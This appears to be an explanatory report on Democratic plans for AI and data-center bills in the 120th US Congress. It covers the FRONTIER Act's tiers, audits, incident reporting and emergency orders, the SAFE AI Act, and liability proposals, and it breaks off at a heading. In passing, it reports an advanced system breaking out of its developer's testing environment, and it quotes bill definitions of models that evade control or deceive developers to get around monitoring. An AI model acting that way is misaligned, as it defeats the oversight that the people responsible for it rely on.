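# Democratic plans for AI and data-center legislation in the 120th US Congress

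## The November 2026 election and the Democrats' announced agenda

Democrats won control of both the House of Representatives and the Senate in the US elections of November 3, 2026. The 120th Congress will replace the Republican-led 119th on January 3, 2027, and sit for two years, with Donald Trump, a Republican, as president. Leading Democrats plan to introduce bills on artificial intelligence (AI) and on data centers, the large buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI systems. In early December 2026, most of these bills were still plans, and few had a published text.

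### Who controls the 120th Congress

Democrats had won 260 of the 435 House seats by December 4, with two races still open, according to Lee (2026), in *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*. Republicans had won 173. No party has held a House majority this large since Democrats won 267 seats in 1990. A bill needs 218 votes if every member votes, so Democrats could lose 42 of their own members and still pass one without Republican help. By contrast, recent House majorities were so narrow that a handful of members could hold up their own party's bills.

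Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, including two held by independents who side with them, and Republicans will have 44. Democrats took nine seats from Republicans, eight of them in states that Trump won in 2024, including Texas, Kansas and Mississippi. Stevenson points out in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?* that on a vote that needs only a simple majority, the leadership can lose five members and still beat a united Republican party. A single Democratic holdout can therefore no longer sink a bill, but a group can, and senators newly elected in Republican-leaning states are obvious candidates to form one.

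On December 1, Senate Democrats chose Chuck Schumer of New York to be majority leader over Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who had the backing of progressive groups. The secret ballot was 38 to 12, according to two people who described it for ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). It was unclear whether the senators missing from those 50 votes were absent or abstained. Two of Van Hollen's six public supporters, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan, want far-reaching rules for AI. But the result is weak evidence of where Senate Democrats stand on AI policy, because the two candidates agree on most issues. MPR News' *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen* (2026) describes the argument as being over whether the party needed a new face after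 Schumer's decade in charge.

House Democrats have picked Hakeem Jeffries of New York as their candidate for Speaker, the chamber's presiding officer. The full House will elect a Speaker when it convenes in January.

### How a bill becomes law

Any member of either chamber can introduce a bill. The chamber then refers it to one or more committees, which specialize by subject, and most bills go no further. A committee's chair decides which bills it will take up, usually by holding hearings and then a "markup", a meeting at which the committee's members propose changes to the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber.

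A bill that clears committee still needs time on the floor, where the whole chamber debates and votes. In the House, the majority's leaders control the schedule and the Rules Committee, which sets the terms of debate. In the Senate, the majority leader decides which bills to bring up. Both chambers have to pass the same text before it goes to the president, who can sign it into law or veto it.

The majority party therefore chairs the committees and controls the calendar. Its leaders can leave a bill they dislike untouched for two years, or give one they favor a hearing, a markup and a vote within weeks. The majority can also call witnesses and demand documents without the president's consent. Its power to pass laws is more limited, because a Senate minority can use the filibuster to block most bills that lack 60 votes, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Adrienne Ramsay,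 a former congressional and federal budget official, told Stevenson that the Democrats had "a strong defensive hand" and "a modest offensive one".

Any AI bill pending in the 119th Congress will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027 unless it becomes law first. To revive it, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, with any changes they like, and start over in committee. A committee vote in 2026 is evidence of support, but it gives a bill no formal head start in the new Congress.

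### What the 119th Congress did about AI

Republicans have controlled both chambers of Congress since January 2025. They have mostly tried to promote AI development and have passed no law restricting how companies build or release AI models. One statute, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, addresses AI indirectly by making it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made fakes. It applies to the people and websites that publish the images, not to the training of models.

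Despite the lack of legislation, members had introduced dozens of bills by mid-September 2026 to regulate the industry or help it grow, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. The White House had sent lawmakers a blueprint for federal AI legislation in March, but in August The Sentinel's *Congress sluggish on federal AI framework* (2026) reported that no federal framework had made it out of committee.

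Narrower bills got further. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, though none had reached the House floor as of September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One would require developers of advanced AI to be open about their practices, report incidents and submit to outside audits. Republicans held the majority on those committees, so at least some of them must have been willing to let the bills through. The bills stalled at the next stage, where party leaders decide what gets a floor vote. Control of that stage changes hands in January, which is the best reason to expect the 120th Congress to vote on more AI bills than the 119th did, whether or not they become law.

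Data centers were a partial exception. On September 16, the day before Saxena's article appeared, the House passed a bill on their energy costs, which the count of AI bills evidently leaves out. The bill would require state utility regulators to consider a standard under which utilities charge data centers the full cost of the new power they need, but regulators could reject the standard. Later that month, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) judged that a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs was the only action Congress could plausibly take before the election.

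Some of the best-known Senate proposals came from Republicans. In mid-September John Kennedy of Louisiana was about to introduce a bill requiring an AI "kill switch", a means of shutting a system down, and Josh Hawley of Missouri had a safety bill. Sanders was calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability across most tasks. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of these proposals. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills the same month. Fast-tracking in the Senate usually means asking for unanimous consent, which a single senator can refuse, so a blocked attempt is weak evidence of how many Republicans would have voted against the bill.

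On September 29 the heads of the leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on the safety of their most capable models. The Democrats' plans start from the fact that such an accord creates no duty that a court or an agency could enforce.

### The agenda as of November 6

Three days after the election, Reuters published the first broad account of the Democrats' plans, based on interviews with lawmakers, congressional aides and advocates. It is available in Claims Journal as *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Democrats planned to shield consumers from rising electricity costs tied to data centers, require independent tests of advanced AI systems, and clarify when AI companies are legally liable for harm their products cause.

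At an event in Washington on November 5, Schumer said that protecting consumers from higher energy costs linked to data centers would be among his priorities for the next year. His statement carries more weight than another senator's would because he will set the Senate's schedule, but he described a goal and no particular bill.

Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, one of the party's leading voices on AI, was mainly responsible for the other two parts. Her deputy chief of staff, Francis Grubar, said she would push a bill requiring independent experts to evaluate leading models against safety standards. Trahan also plans a second bill, which would make clear that a company can have to answer for harmful acts by its AI systems. Grubar did not say who would write the standards, which models would count as leading, or what would happen to a model that failed.

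Other Democrats were less specific or wanted something different. Zoe Lofgren of California, who is seeking to chair the House Science Committee, promised "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation", which commits her to very little. El-Sayed had campaigned for an independent agency with the power to police AI companies, which goes well beyond a testing requirement. Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, which represents the party's left wing, talked more about oversight than legislation and wanted AI executives to testify under oath.

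In June 2026, a House Democratic panel that included Ted Lieu of California was already looking at AI policies to take up if the party won, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). The article also reported that some Democrats were working toward a compromise with Republicans while others wanted sweeping regulation, and that a leading House Democrat had undercut a bipartisan draft plan. The election gave those who want sweeping regulation more reason to hold out for it. Democrats still need Republican votes, however, so the disagreement will probably return as soon as there is legislative text to debate.

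Public opinion is part of the Democrats' case for moving quickly. A Reuters poll published in October found that most voters thought the Trump administration and Congress were not taking the risks of AI seriously enough, and that most wanted new regulations. In a Quinnipiac poll cited in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*, 91 percent of Americans said the country should establish safety guardrails for AI systems. Agreement that wide is possible partly because "guardrails" can mean many different things, and the figure doesn't show which bill voters would support.

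### What existed on paper in early December

Reports about the agenda often don't distinguish between bills that members have introduced, drafts they have circulated and bills they have only said they will write. In early December, Democrats could not yet introduce their bills for the 120th Congress because it had not met. The bills with formal status were all from the 119th: the 11 that House committees approved over the summer, the data-center bill that the House passed on September 16, and the many others still in committee. Their texts are public and specific enough to criticize, and members will probably reintroduce some of them in January with few changes.

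The bipartisan plan that Roll Call described in June was a draft. Sponsors circulate drafts to collect comments and find allies, and can rewrite or drop them without a vote.

In November, Reuters mostly reported what Democrats intended to do. As of November 6, that included Trahan's two bills and Schumer's promise on energy costs. On December 3, the trade publication Broadband Breakfast reported that Representative Greg Landsman of Ohio planned to combine proposals on data centers' electricity costs, water use and secrecy in one "mega" bill. These statements are decent evidence of members' priorities but don't reliably indicate what a law would require, because companies fight hardest over definitions, thresholds and penalties, which are usually settled last.

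### The main positions

The people now arguing over these plans hold five broad positions, and some hold more than one of them.

- **Mandatory testing.** Trahan and others want the law to require outside experts to examine the most capable models, and the FRONTIER Act would have government-licensed bodies assess the safety measures of the companies that train them.
- **Legal liability.** Supporters want it to be clear that a company whose AI system causes harm can be made to pay for it in court.
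- **A ban on the most dangerous development.** Sanders has called on Congress to pause advanced AI and prohibit superintelligence.
- **Protection for household electricity bills.** Schumer and Landsman, among others, want to keep the cost of powering data centers from falling on ordinary customers.
- **No new federal mandates.** Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules on AI, and McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expects stiff opposition from an administration with a hands-off policy toward the technology.

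## The case for mandatory testing and incident reporting

No federal law requires the makers of frontier models, the most capable general AI models, to let outsiders examine the models or to tell the government when one gets out of control. Supporters of mandatory testing want Congress to require both. They include Trahan, her fellow House Democrat Don Beyer, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who sponsored the most detailed bill with Trahan. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell of Washington, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, has her own plan.

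Supporters of mandatory testing argue that AI companies have a conflict of interest. A company that has spent billions of dollars on a model has strong reasons to release it, and it holds nearly all the evidence about whether the model is safe. Safety claims still rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or on assessors they choose, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). Customers and regulators therefore have little way to tell a careful developer from a careless one. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," Rep. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

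Voluntary promises don't remove the conflict, because a company can narrow or drop them when they become expensive. On September 16, 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) and organizations including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders. The groups welcomed companies' recent commitments to be more open but objected that the companies decide how far those commitments go. They asked for government safety standards and mandatory, independent audits.

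Supporters also want the law to cover unreleased models. Developers use their newest models internally, sometimes for months, and an accident at that stage can hurt people who never agreed to use the product. When the House sponsors introduced their bill in July, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, pointed out that an advanced system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Beyer made a similar case in September when he led a bipartisan push for AI rules, citing cyberattacks and risks to national security (Common Dreams, *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*, 2026).

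Incidents like these are good evidence for a reporting duty, which only requires a company to share what it already knows. A government office that hears from every developer could also notice a pattern that no single company would see. The incidents are weaker evidence for outside assessment, because it's unclear whether an assessor would have spotted the problem in advance. The case for assessment depends on how good the assessors are.

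### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The bill grew out of a much larger one, a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Obernolte and Trahan released it on June 4, 2026, along with a joint article arguing that AI policy will last only if both parties write it (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Besides frontier models, the draft covered workforce training, AI literacy, cybersecurity and international standards (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*).

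Seven weeks later, on July 23, the two sponsors introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them. In an endorsement that Rep. Lori Trahan's office circulated, Daniel Parshall, who runs the Canary Institute for AI Policy, called the pace astounding for Congress and said the revision had closed gaps in the draft. Separating the frontier provisions gave members who disagree about the rest of AI policy a narrower bill to support. Scott Franklin of Florida, one of the Republican sponsors, stressed that the bill would apply only to a handful of companies and not to startups.

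The FRONTIER Act is the best guide to what mandatory testing would involve because it is the only current plan with a full public text, although it will lapse in January.

### Which companies the bill covers

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other substantial modification. Any company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". Two higher tiers depend on the finances of the company and its affiliates over the previous 36 months.

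| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Public report on each new model; incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published safety framework; annual audit; registration; regular reports on risks from internal use |
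| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

A company has to pass both financial tests to enter a tier. This spares small firms, but a laboratory that had raised and spent $20 billion on research without selling anything would stay in the lowest tier, with no audit or outside assessment, however capable its models were.

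The computing threshold has a similar weakness. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. Developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less computing power, so a dangerous model might eventually fall below 10^26 operations, and Congress would then have to amend the law to cover it.

### What counts as a catastrophe or an incident

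The bill is about rare, very large harms. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- It gives help that is not publicly available in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
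- It acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government and risks from information that people could readily find elsewhere. The single-incident rule excludes harm that builds up slowly, such as thousands of small frauds by the same model.

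Companies have to report four kinds of "critical safety incident." Three can occur before anyone is hurt: someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) or steals or alters them; a developer loses control of a model; or a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. The fourth is actual harm from a catastrophic risk.

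The bill does not define "loss of control", which is probably the most important phrase in the list. A company could argue that a model that left its test environment for an hour was never out of control, and a regulator could argue the opposite.

### The safety framework and the annual audit

Every large developer would have to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" for managing catastrophic risks. The developer would have to state what level of ability in a model it considers dangerous, how it tests for that ability, how it decides whether to release the model or use it internally, how it secures model weights, and how it responds to incidents. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements within 180 days of the law's enactment, and companies would have a year from enactment to publish their frameworks.

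The developer would still choose its own danger thresholds, subject to whatever minimum the Under Secretary sets. It could also change its framework, but would have to publish a justification within 30 days if the change is significant. The developer could still weaken a safety promise, but the publication requirement would make it harder to do so quietly.

An outside auditor would check once a year whether the company had followed its framework. The auditor and the company could not have a financial interest in each other, and the company could not make payment depend on the result. The auditor would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records. The company would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. Such an audit could catch a company breaking its own rules but would give little protection if those rules were weak.

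### The continuing outside assessment

An independent verification organization (IVO), an outside body licensed by the Under Secretary, would judge whether a very large developer's safety measures are good enough. It would examine the company's framework, management, monitoring and response to the risks it finds, including risks from models in internal use, and report to the company and the Under Secretary at least every six months.

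Under the IVO's standard, safety measures are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. There is no fixed limit on risk, so a very useful model could pass with a level of danger that would disqualify a less useful one. Two competent assessors could easily disagree about this comparison.

When an IVO finds a weakness, the company has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do about the recommended fixes. The IVO then has seven days to say whether that is adequate, and the company must send the Under Secretary a further report within 30 days of receiving the original assessment. If the IVO concludes that new information undermines an earlier favorable finding, it must issue a supplemental report within seven days. The Under Secretary can also demand an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident.

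"Mandatory testing" is therefore a loose name for what the July bill requires. An IVO may test models as part of its work, but no model has to pass a test before release. The developer has to publish a report on each new model by the day it comes out, but can release it between IVO assessments without anyone's approval. The bill also doesn't expressly require the developer to carry out the IVO's recommendations. A developer can be fined for failing to answer an assessment, but one that answers on time and then does too little faces no stated penalty unless the danger becomes an emergency.

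### Two 72-hour deadlines

The bill contains two separate deadlines of 72 hours, which are easy to confuse because both concern warnings to the Commerce Department.

Developers of every size would have to report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it has happened. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident. Large developers would also send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

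The other deadline applies to IVOs. An IVO that concludes a model's inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, even if no incident has occurred. The Secretary can then consider an emergency order.

Incident reports would be confidential. State attorneys general could opt in to receive them, and from January 2028 Congress would get an annual summary with the companies' names removed. The bill doesn't set up a way to warn other developers, who may be running similar systems with the same flaw. This weakens one of the better arguments for reporting, that companies can learn from each other's accidents.

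### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could use a two-stage process to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

1. **Provisional order, up to 45 days.** The Secretary needs only a preliminary determination. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. It can ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide, with the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports the order.
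2. **Final order, 90 days.** The Secretary has to set out the facts and reasons in writing, and has to act while the provisional order is still in force. The Secretary can renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time, each time with a new finding based on current facts.

These deadlines leave little spare time. If a developer asked for a hearing on the tenth day and the Secretary took the full 30 days to decide, the provisional order would have only five days left.

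An order would normally extend to modified versions of the model and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, so a company could not avoid the order by making small changes. Only the federal court in Washington, D.C., could review an order, and it could hear only constitutional claims until a final order was issued. A developer could therefore lose the use of its best model for 45 days on a preliminary judgment. In exchange, companies would get some protection from improvised government action, because the bill makes these orders the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

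### A worked example

Suppose a developer has trained a model above the 10^26 threshold, and over the past 36 months has taken in $6 billion in revenue and spent $12 billion on AI development. It passes both tests for a very large frontier developer ($5 billion and $10 billion). The duties accumulate from tier to tier, so the company would have to do all of the following:

- Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
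- Register with the Commerce Department, publish and follow a safety framework, undergo an annual audit and report regularly on risks from internal use.
- Hire an IVO, give it access and respond to its findings.

If the company had revenue of $4.9 billion and the same spending, it would be a large developer and would not need an IVO, but it would still have all its other duties.

If the company denied its IVO access to records for 30 days, it could owe up to $30 million, because the maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation and each day counts as a separate violation. That is 0.5 percent of its revenue over the three years, or about five and a half days of revenue. Operating without a current registration for 30 days would cost it $10,000 a day, or $300,000 in total. Defying an emergency order for 30 days could cost it up to $10 million a day, or $300 million in total, and a person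 who willfully broke the order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

A company competing closely with rivals might accept a penalty of $1 million a day if complying meant delaying an important model. But the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general could also ask a court to order it to comply. The $10 million penalty is much harder to absorb because it is nearly twice this company's average daily revenue of about $5.5 million.

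### Criticisms of the July bill

Critics who favor regulation have made some of the most specific objections. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* credits the sponsors with fixing some problems in the June draft but objects that the new bill gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the June draft included whistleblower protections, so the sponsors evidently left them out when they separated the frontier provisions.

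As a partial substitute, the bill would let members of the public report a critical safety incident confidentially, and nothing in the text stops employees from using that channel. But it covers only incidents, so someone who knew that their employer had misled an auditor would have no comparable way to report it. The bill also doesn't ban firing employees who speak up. Since audits and assessments depend heavily on what insiders are willing to say, this omission is serious, and it would be fairly easy to fix.

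A second objection concerns timing. Brad Carson, ARI's president, said that the market for outside assessors will take years to develop, while the bill's override of state AI safety laws would begin at once. The bill's schedule supports his first point. If it became law on July 1, 2027, the Under Secretary would have until late December to write the licensing rules. Very large developers would then have a year from the first license to hire an IVO, so even if a license came immediately, the requirement might not apply to them until the end of 2028. If the Under Secretary never licensed anyone, the requirement would never take effect, so an administration that disliked the law could block its most demanding part by not issuing licenses.

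Carson also objected to letting the developer of a risky model decide whether to release it. Developers have a strong incentive to judge that the benefits outweigh the dangers. An IVO would check that judgment at the largest companies, but its opinion alone could not block a release. Letting the government decide would amount to a licensing system for AI models, a much bigger step than the July sponsors proposed.

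Earlier criticism of the June draft focused on state law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it harmful overall because of the state laws it would override. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed it on similar grounds (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, a sponsor of the July bill, described that bill as imperfect and only a first step.

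### Trahan's November revisions

On November 19, 2026, Trahan released a section-by-section summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and said the full text would follow, according to the news release carried by Targeted News Service. Three of the revisions concern the weaknesses of the July version.

The most important is a power to order a developer to correct specific faults. In July the sponsors provided for recommendations from an IVO and for emergency suspension, with little in between. A correction order could deal with a serious weakness before it became an emergency, and it partly addresses Carson's complaint that developers make the final decision. How much this power adds will depend on what the government must prove to use it.

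The updated bill would also extend incident reporting to near misses, events that came close to causing harm. Near misses are more common than disasters, so regulators would have more to learn from, although a loose definition could leave them with too many trivial reports.

Finally, companies would have to report incidents they should have known about. Under the July text, the 72-hour reporting period begins only when a company learns the relevant facts, so a company that monitors its models badly has less to report than one that monitors them well. The new rule would remove much of that advantage, but it would lead to disputes over what a reasonable company would have noticed.

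None of these three changes protects whistleblowers or brings forward the date by which companies need an IVO. A deadline for the first license, or an interim assessor, would deal with the delay.

### The SAFE AI Act and Cantwell's framework

Beyer, Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of a competing bill on the same day as Trahan's summary. Their Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks, report incidents and be more open. It would also add civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Maloy said that companies should be able to show they have done their homework before powerful systems are widely used, and that the bill would bring in outsiders to check.

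These are mostly the same tools as in the FRONTIER Act, and merging the two bills looks feasible. The clearest difference is that the SAFE AI Act would set a federal minimum and leave states free to require more. The sponsors' announcement gives no size threshold, reporting deadline or penalty amount, and Beyer said they were still collecting advice on the legislative text. A Republican is willing to sponsor mandatory rules that leave room for the states, but it is too early to say which companies would face them.

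In October, Cantwell had released her own plan, which Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes as a comprehensive framework for "catastrophic" AI risks.

| Plan | Latest status | Outside examination | Incident reporting | Power to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Introduced July 23, 2026 | Annual audit for large developers; continuing IVO assessment for very large ones | Within 72 hours of learning of an incident | Emergency orders of up to 45 days, then 90 days, renewable |
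| FRONTIER Act, November update | Summary released November 19, 2026; full text to follow | Independent evaluation | Adds near misses and incidents a developer should have known about | Adds orders to correct specific faults |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline released November 19, 2026 | Outsiders check companies' safety work | Required; deadline not announced | Emergency power to stop dangerous models |
| Cantwell's plan | Framework released October 2026 | Framework only | Framework only | Framework only |

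Cantwell's plan may matter more than its early stage suggests. She is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, which would naturally handle a bill on frontier models, and the senior Democrat on a committee normally becomes its chair when the party wins the majority. House Democrats could pass Trahan's or Beyer's version with votes to spare, but they would probably have to negotiate its details with Cantwell before it could reach the president.

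## The case for making AI companies liable in court

The testing bills would let the government fine developers that break safety rules, but a fine doesn't compensate the people harmed. Liability, a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, lets an injured person sue and have a court decide who pays. Trahan wants federal law to make AI companies easier to sue, as do Democratic senators Dick Durbin of Illinois and Chris Murphy of Connecticut and the Republican Josh Hawley.

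Supporters also expect liability to prevent harm. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) explains that a company that will have to pay for accidents has a financial reason to find and fix dangers before releasing a product. This incentive can work without a regulator predicting what will go wrong, but only if victims have a realistic chance of winning in court.

The Trump administration also supports holding AI companies liable, but under existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, argue that existing liability laws work better than new rules. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether existing law would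 make a company pay.

### Negligence, product liability and strict liability

Most of the relevant law is tort law, the law of civil wrongs. State courts developed much of it case by case, so it varies by state. Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that tort law is for now the main law governing the physical dangers of frontier models, because there is so little regulation of them. An injured person can usually bring more than one kind of claim.

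- **Negligence** is a failure to take reasonable care. The claimant has to prove that the company did less than a reasonable company would have done, and that this caused a foreseeable kind of harm.
- **Product liability** makes manufacturers and sellers answer for defective products. A product can be defective because of its design or because it lacks adequate warnings. In many states, a claimant who attacks the design has to show that a safer one was feasible.
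- **Strict liability** applies even to a company that took every reasonable precaution. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of a person hit by rubble from a neighbor's dynamite and one bitten by a neighbor's pet tiger. Courts apply it to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and put other people at serious risk however carefully someone carries them out. Some product claims are also strict, but the claimant still has to prove a defect.

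The choice between negligence and strict liability matters a great deal for AI because the company holds most of the evidence of carelessness. A claimant suing for negligence may need internal test results, training records and an expert who can interpret them. Under strict liability, the claimant doesn't need most of that and can focus on what the system did.

### What is unsettled when the cause is an AI system

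Courts disagree about whether software is a product. Product liability law developed around physical goods, and courts have applied it inconsistently to software and AI, according to the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures written by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. If a court decides that an AI system is a service, the claimant usually has to prove negligence.

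A second problem is that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, can do things its developer neither programmed nor fully foresaw. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that this weakens the link between human intent and the system's behavior, on which much of tort law depends. A defendant could say that the agent's unexpected act broke the chain of causation, as a stranger's crime sometimes does. California's AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but the claimant must still prove negligence or a defect (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 316 (Krell)*, 2025).

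Treating an AI agent like an employee doesn't solve the problem either. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, from the research institute LawAI, points out that an employer has to pay for an employee's wrongdoing at work only if the employee committed a tort. Software has no legal duties to breach, so on a strict reading there is no tort for the employer to answer for. LawAI discusses giving agents legal duties as a way around this.

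It is also unclear which company should be held liable. The developer trained the model, a deployer may have built it into a service, and a user gave it a task. Each can plausibly blame the others. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) finds that the remaining gaps in liability for agents are especially large for model developers.

Finally, Section 230 of the Communications Act shields platforms from liability for content posted by users, according to PYMNTS. Whether it covers AI output is uncertain. A chatbot composes its own sentences, so a court could decide that the company helped create them and isn't protected. The company could argue that the model merely reworks what other people wrote. The law's sponsors, Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, have said it doesn't cover generative AI, but their view doesn't bind courts. Section 230 should matter less when an AI agent breaks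 into a computer, because the victim's complaint is about the intrusion rather than published content.

### Lawsuits over chatbots

The best-known ruling so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued Google and the company behind the Character.AI chatbot app in a Florida federal court in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. Her claims included negligence, defective design and failure to warn. In May 2025 the judge let most of the case go forward and treated the app as a product for claims about its design. The UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites the case as a sign that courts are beginning to apply product law to AI.

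The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial. The ruling helps other claimants, but it decided only that Garcia's claims could proceed, and other courts don't have to follow it. More claimants are suing, including one who alleges that Google's AI at a school triggered a teenager's mental health crisis, as Claims Journal reported on November 5, 2026.

These cases involve people who used a chatbot themselves. Trahan's draft is meant to address attacks by an AI agent on the computers of someone who may never have used the product or agreed to any terms, and who has to explain why the developer owed them anything.

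### Trahan's CLAIM Act

On October 7, 2026, Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to the news release Targeted News Service carried. The liability bill her office promised in November is probably a version of this draft.

The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers when agents cause harm (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Most importantly, a developer would be responsible even if it had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc. Under ordinary negligence law, a careful developer generally wins, so this change goes well beyond "clarifying" the law, which is how her office described the planned bill.

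There is a good argument for such a rule when the victim is a stranger, who, unlike a customer, cannot read the warnings, negotiate a price or choose another product. The developer is also better able to make the agent safer. But the rule would make developers pay for some harms that a deployer could have prevented more cheaply, for example by not giving an agent access to the open internet. The final bill will need a rule for dividing the cost in those cases.

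### The Durbin and Hawley AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act* is the most detailed liability bill. Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced it on September 29, 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee. Durbin did not run for reelection in 2026, so Hawley would need a new Democratic partner to reintroduce it after it lapses in January.

The bill would create a right to sue in federal court over harm from an AI system. It has no size threshold and covers almost any software that uses algorithms to make or assist predictions, recommendations or decisions. That could include a small firm's scheduling tool as well as a frontier model. A claimant could win against a developer by proving any one of the following:

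- The developer failed to take reasonable care in the design, and this caused the harm.
- The developer failed to take reasonable care in giving instructions or warnings, and this caused the harm.
- The product did not live up to a specific promise the developer had made about it.
- The product was defective and unreasonably dangerous when someone used or misused it in a foreseeable way. Here the developer is strictly liable, even if it took "all possible care".

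The bill would help claimants with the difficulties described above. It settles whether AI systems are products by defining them that way. It counts "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a product's design, so a developer could not easily deny responsibility for something the model learned by itself. A court could also infer a defect without proof of exactly what went wrong, if defects ordinarily cause that kind of accident and other causes were not solely responsible.

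The developer would be the main defendant. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it and caused the harm. It could also be held liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. Otherwise, the court would have to dismiss the deployer on request once a solvent developer was in the case. Neither company could use its terms of service to waive the victim's rights.

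The bill's sponsors are mainly extending familiar product rules to AI, so it is less radical than it may sound. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the bill borrows from a model law by the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts state legislation.

### Other routes in the Senate

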